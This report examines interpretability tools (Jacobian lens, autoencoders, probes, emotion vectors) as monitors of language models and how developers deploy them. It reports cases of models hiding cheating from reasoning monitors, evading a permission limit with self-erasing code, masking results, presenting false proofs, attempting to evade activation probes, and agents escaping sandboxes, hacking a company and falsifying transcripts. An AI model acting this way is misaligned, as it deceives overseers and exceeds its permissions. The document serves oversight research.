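*When Monitors Fail, the Model Still Knows* is a rare test on the harder kind of output, the kind trained to pass a monitor. The researchers rewarded open models both for completing a task and for satisfying a monitor that read their reasoning. In one setting the models could have solved programming problems honestly, and in the other they could earn the reward only by cheating. The models learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating. Linear probes on the activations behind that reasoning still caught a large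 share of the cheating after the text monitor failed.

This is the best evidence here that internal monitors can keep working when the text is no longer informative. It is weaker evidence that an overseer would need an internal monitor, because the monitor that failed read only the reasoning. The finished code might have revealed the cheating, as with OpenAI's cheating model. A stronger test would be to save copies of the model throughout such training and, at the same false-alarm rate, compare the probe on each copy with an equally well-trained monitor that reads both the reasoning and the code.

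## How reliable internal readings are and how developers use them

The researchers who compared monitors could score them because they knew the right answer in every case. An auditor who applies an internal reader to a new model usually doesn't know the right answers, so must judge whether to believe the reading. Readings from the Jacobian lens and from natural language autoencoders have led auditors to real faults, such as the mistranslated training data behind the Russian replies. Both tools also produce readings that are wrong or unrelated to what the model does next.

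### Words the model does not act on

The Jacobian lens averages over many contexts, so some of the words it lists will be irrelevant to the current one. In a public review that Anthropic requested, an outside interpretability researcher gives the example of Michael Jordan. At the token "Jordan", a model looks up several facts about him, including "basketball" and "Chicago", before later words determine which one is relevant. If the question turns out to be about his sport, "Chicago" was in the model's internal state but probably had no effect on the answer.

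The reviewer found the lens clearly useful for suggesting explanations and less useful for confirming them. The case where Claude Opus 4.5 seemed to treat invented search results as a prompt injection was the most impressive, because the reviewer hadn't thought of that explanation on first reading. The reviewer was more sceptical about using the lens to watch for hidden deception, and expected many false positives.

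The reviewer also questions the blackmail experiment, in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 mostly stopped calling the scenario a test after researchers removed 28 lens directions. Removing the direction for "fake" makes a model less likely to write "fake", however it interprets the scenario. What the model writes can affect what it does, so the change in its text may have caused some of the change in behaviour. The reviewer still expects part of the effect to be real, because the unaltered model never attempted blackmail, even in runs where it didn't mention a test.

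In an informal test, one reader of the review tried the lens on a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters that follows hints without saying so. The lens scored 0.746 at detecting this, compared with 0.690 for a simple classifier based on word frequencies. The reader had decided in advance not to count a lead this small as evidence that the lens was better. On control inputs with nothing to find, the lens scored 0.591, which the reader treated as chance level, suggesting that it didn't falsely detect concealment.

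### Concepts the reader cannot express

The lens covers only single-token concepts. Many models write numbers one digit at a time, so the lens has no entry for 22 in those models, even if they represent 22 as one quantity.

The reviewer's group found an example in Qwen 3.6 27B, whose vocabulary includes many Chinese tokens, some of which hold a whole phrase such as "what does it mean". The lens showed this phrase after the line "the drummer boy marched in line," when a line break suggested that the text might not be ordinary prose, and shortly afterwards it showed "song" and "poem". The phrase appeared less when the researchers added text that made the genre clear, and steering against it made the model worse at working out ambiguous contexts. These results are preliminary, but if they hold up, a model with a mostly English vocabulary may do the same thing without the lens being able to show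 it, because the phrase has no single English token. The lens may miss a thought such as "keep this from the user" for the same reason.

A natural language autoencoder can write whole phrases, but it reads only one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that a version trained on a layer just before the middle of their misaligned model mentioned the model's aim of pleasing reward models. A version trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model often mentioned particular biases, such as one toward chocolate in recipes, but never reward models. An auditor with only the second version would have seen the biases but missed the aim that connects them. The researchers also suspect that models can't put some information into words. For example, a model with a planted trigger might be unable to describe the trigger even though other methods can detect it.

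### A failed replication

A self-described beginner tested the Jacobian lens on two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, and found that the older logit lens did better almost everywhere. The first test used 60 prompts and checked how high each lens ranked the token that the model would write next. The logit lens ranked it higher at all 11 layers tested in the smaller model and at 22 of 23 in the larger one. At the remaining layer, the token's median rank was 220 with the Jacobian lens and 221 with the logit lens.

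This test favours the logit lens, because the Jacobian lens isn't designed to predict the next token in a particular text. The second test was fairer, since it covered tokens up to five places ahead. The Jacobian lens still did worse, by 8 to 9 nats at the layer tested in the smaller model, which means it gave those tokens less than a two-thousandth of the probability that the logit lens gave them.

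The author also describes two ways the tests could have misled. First, a lens can get good ranks by always listing common tokens, whatever the text is about. Removing a built-in bias towards common tokens worsened the Jacobian lens's median rank at the first layer from 2,759 to 40,992 and the logit lens's from 43 to 910, although the logit lens stayed ahead. Second, a lens can score well even when its top tokens are uninformative. When the author kept only the largest 1 per cent of the Jacobian lens's weights, it won at 7 of 11 layers, but it had only nine different top tokens across all 60 prompts, all of them filler such as commas and spaces.

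The replication is good evidence that the Jacobian lens can fail on small, old models, but much weaker evidence about large ones, partly because the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The author fitted the Jacobian lens on 30 texts, and later on 150, while Anthropic used 1,000. The smaller samples probably don't explain the failure, since Anthropic found that ten texts work almost as well. The reviewer's group used 25 texts and reproduced several of Anthropic's experiments on Qwen 3.6 27B.

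The lens is sensitive to which text positions it is fitted on. When the author left out the first 32 positions of each text, the lens's typical rank in the early layers improved from 8,320 to 408. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a similar problem in larger models, where some positions contribute very noisy derivatives that corrupt the average. For example, if nine positions give a derivative of 1 and a tenth gives 50, the average is 5.9, which isn't close to either value.

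The J++ lens, an improved version of the original lens, sorts activations into clusters, fits a separate conversion to each, and learns weights that mostly discard the bad clusters. It also filters out meaningless words. In its creators' tests, it showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original, though they present this as early work. Some of the stray words in the original lens's readings may therefore come from that lens's averaging and not from the model.

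### Descriptions the activation does not support

A false description is harder to spot than a stray word because it reads like an explanation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran their autoencoder for Claude Opus 4.6 on ordinary texts and had a smaller model check each claim the autoencoder made about them. For a passage on Korean historical records, one description named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a royal chronicle that the passage didn't mention. Most false claims were, like this one, related to the topic but wrong in detail.

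The autoencoders made false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly flat during training while the reconstructions improved. One reason may be that naming the wrong chronicle from the right dynasty helps rebuild the activation nearly as much as naming the right one. On average, deleting a true claim damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims.

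These checks also cover only claims about the input. An error rate measured on historical facts may not apply to claims about a model's motives, which usually matter more to an auditor.

The part of the autoencoder that writes the descriptions is itself a full language model, so it could add its own inferences. An activation that represents an engineer, an affair and a planned shutdown might lead it to write that the scenario looks like a test, even if the monitored model had not concluded that. A linear probe has much less capacity to do this.

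Another problem with activation oracles is that the auditor's question suggests an answer. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reworded the question, the scores of the oracles they had trained shifted by around 10 per cent. One oracle, when asked about a model's response to a query on bypassing electronic locks, gave a confident explanation about memorable brand names.

Interventions are a better check, but their results can also be ambiguous. In one test, Opus 4.6 completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". The description of the model's activation at the end of that line mentioned "rabbit", which suggested that the model had already planned its rhyme. The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, turned the difference into a steering vector, and got the new rhyme about half the time. But when they replaced the activation with one rebuilt from the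 edited description, the rhyme didn't change. The same replacement worked consistently in Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning. A failed intervention may therefore mean that the description is wrong, or only that the researcher picked the wrong layer.

### Whether different readers agree

If one reader can't be trusted alone, agreement between two would help. Peiris (2026), in *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, points out that Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview leaves this open where it matters most. Anthropic used sparse-autoencoder features, written descriptions of activations, and emotion vectors, which are directions associated with 171 emotions. Its researchers had derived such vectors from stories that Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about each emotion. Anthropic reported different tools for different kinds of misbehaviour:

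| Behaviour | Emotion vectors | Sparse-autoencoder features | Written descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive actions by an agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Concealing a violation | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cheating after repeated failure | Yes | No | No |

In one of the concealment episodes, the model got around a permission limit with code that then erased itself. In another, it widened a confidence interval to make its result look less suspicious. Features for concealment and avoiding suspicion were active, but Anthropic didn't report the emotion vector readings.

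Peiris considers two explanations of what the emotion vectors measure. The model may have something that works like emotions and drives its behaviour. Or it may represent its situation, such as having few options left or being observed, and the vectors measure the part of that representation that people tend to describe in emotional language.

Peiris finds the second explanation more convincing, partly because of an episode in which the model tried to prove something unprovable. The "desperate" vector rose during the honest attempts and fell when the model settled on a trivial trick. Vectors for hope and satisfaction then rose as it presented an incorrect proof. This doesn't rule out the first explanation, since a person might also feel relieved after finding a shortcut and satisfied with a wrong proof. Stronger evidence for the second explanation is that positive emotion vectors made the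 destructive actions more common, while negative ones made them less common. A vector for perfectionism, a character trait rather than an emotion, also made them less common.

A monitor needs a score that rises when the model misbehaves, and which explanation is right matters less. If the emotion vectors stay flat while the concealment features are active, a monitor based on emotion vectors will miss the concealment. The unprovable theorem case also suggests a timing problem, because a desperation alarm would sound while the model was still trying honestly and stop once it decided to cheat.

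In the system card's one direct comparison, a feature for unsafe code has a cosine similarity of only about 0.13 with its ten nearest emotion vectors, so no single emotion vector captures much of it. Anthropic hasn't published this figure for the concealment features. Peiris suggests calculating it and running the emotion probes on the concealment episodes, which should take Anthropic little effort because the transcripts already exist.

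### Models that change their own states

Internal readings would also be less reliable if a model could alter its activations on request. Jack Lindsey tested this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, published in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* in October 2025. He asked Claude models to write out a sentence while either thinking or not thinking about an unrelated word. The models represented the word more strongly when told to think about it.

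In 2026 other researchers repeated the test on 14 open-weight models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Tulu 3 families, with between 270 million and 235 billion parameters. For each of 50 words, they made a vector from the model's activations when asked about that word. They then measured its cosine similarity with the model's state while it copied the sentence:

control = similarity("think about it") − similarity("don't think about it")

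To compare models, they divided this gap, at the layer where it was largest, by its standard deviation across 50 sentences. Every model represented the word more strongly than the baseline when told to think about it. When models were told not to think about it, the representation usually stayed close to the baseline, often slightly above. Prompts that only mentioned the word produced a much smaller gap, so the word's presence in the prompt doesn't explain the result.

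The gap showed no clear trend with model size. Even the smallest model had it, so the researchers suspect a simple mechanism, in which "think about" marks the word as worth attending to, rather than any awareness of the model's own states. A higher similarity also shows only that the word was more strongly represented, not that the model was reasoning about it.

The same researchers tested whether this control was enough to evade a monitor. They told Qwen3-32B to answer questions about dangerous knowledge wrongly on purpose, which cut its accuracy from 74 to 22 per cent, and applied a deception probe to its visible answers. They then added one of three instructions meant to lower the probe's score. One told the model that a probe was reading its activations and asked it to suppress whatever the probe detects. The model still gave deliberately wrong answers in 88 to 92 per cent of cases, down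 from 94 per cent, and the probe worked about as well as before. Qwen3-14B couldn't evade the probe either.

Adding a concept to an activation therefore seems much easier than removing traces of what the model is doing. The evidence comes from two mid-sized models, one kind of probe and 100 dangerous-knowledge questions per condition, so a small loss of accuracy could have gone unnoticed. GPT-6 Astra follows instructions about its reasoning text far better than earlier models did, but nobody has shown whether its control over its activations has improved similarly. Training pressure can also make monitors uninformative, whether they read internal states or reasoning text.

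### What developers do now

Anthropic uses internal readings more openly than its competitors, but gives them a limited role. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) explains that the company's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely and towards safety work that can be useful sooner. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so a monitor that reads text may catch less. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate activations into text, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary safeguard.

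Compute also limits this use. A natural language autoencoder writes about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take 5 million tokens. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for transcripts longer than 10,000 tokens, and many agent transcripts are much longer.

Sampling is cheaper but can miss a brief signal. If a suspicion is readable at 20 tokens out of 5,000, the chance that 50 randomly chosen tokens include at least one of them is

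1 − (1 − 20/5,000)^50 ≈ 18 per cent

Simple probes avoid this problem because they can check every token, and Google DeepMind uses them to screen requests to Gemini. Its interpretability team announced a change of direction much like Anthropic's a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025). The team said it was moving from reverse-engineering models to solving specific safety problems.

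OpenAI relies mainly on monitoring its models' reasoning text. In December 2025 it wrote that this can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, call this monitoring an important part of the company's safety strategy. They also released most of the datasets OpenAI uses to measure how well it works.

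OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the reasoning text during training, so that it remains useful as evidence. It has disclosed accidental lapses that affected several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant. It found no clear loss of monitorability, though it couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. A commentator on the GPT-6 Astra system card noted that OpenAI had no internal monitoring to fall back on and was increasing its investment in other methods. The decline in Astra's monitorability is therefore more serious for OpenAI than it would be for a company that already runs a second kind of monitor.

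The UK government's guidance doesn't assume that monitoring either outputs or internal states is enough. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its "actions, outputs, and other available evidence", which could include activations. AISI also warns that the limits of many monitoring techniques are poorly understood. It wants monitoring to trigger automatic safeguards or human review. If a tool for reading activations often produces made-up details, it is better suited to prompting a review than to blocking an action by itself.

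### Who can look inside

All of these readings require the model's weights, or at least activations recorded by someone with the weights. Anthropic and Google can read their own models, and anyone can read an open-weight model, but an outside overseer of a closed model usually gets only its outputs.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) reports that they worked from about 1,300 transcripts and the agents' message board. They couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't either. METR's 91-page report never uses the words "activation" or "interpretability".

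Henry uses the incident to argue for reading what models compute, but it is at least as strong an argument for running monitors that already exist. In its report, OpenAI estimates in hindsight that its current reasoning monitor, which wasn't running at the time, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach.

The incident shows why investigators might want the model's weights afterwards: they could rerun the model over its log to recover its activations. This works only if the developer has kept the model available and the log is accurate. METR found that the agents had made small-scale falsifications in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, and it couldn't rule out better forgeries. Running the model over a falsified passage would produce activations for words it never wrote.

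Limited access can also affect audits before release. In an auditing exercise published in 2025, a team with only ordinary user access failed to find an aim that researchers had trained a model to hide. A later comparison of eight techniques found that the most effective were analysing the training data and examining sparse-autoencoder features, neither of which an ordinary user can do. The evidence is thin because only one team had such limited access, and it doesn't separate the value of having the weights from that of having the training data. The researchers also found that a method needing only outputs was promising. They got the model to speak as a different character that knew the secret but was less inclined to keep it.

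A developer could run the internal readings itself and share the results. The overseer would then have to trust the developer's choice of tool, layer and tokens, any of which can determine whether a hidden aim shows up. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes instead that independent evaluators work inside the company and test its claims, including that monitors cover every internal use of its models and would detect an agent that had gone rogue. Apollo Research has announced a first pilot with OpenAI. If the developer agreed, these evaluators could also examine activations without the weights leaving its computers.
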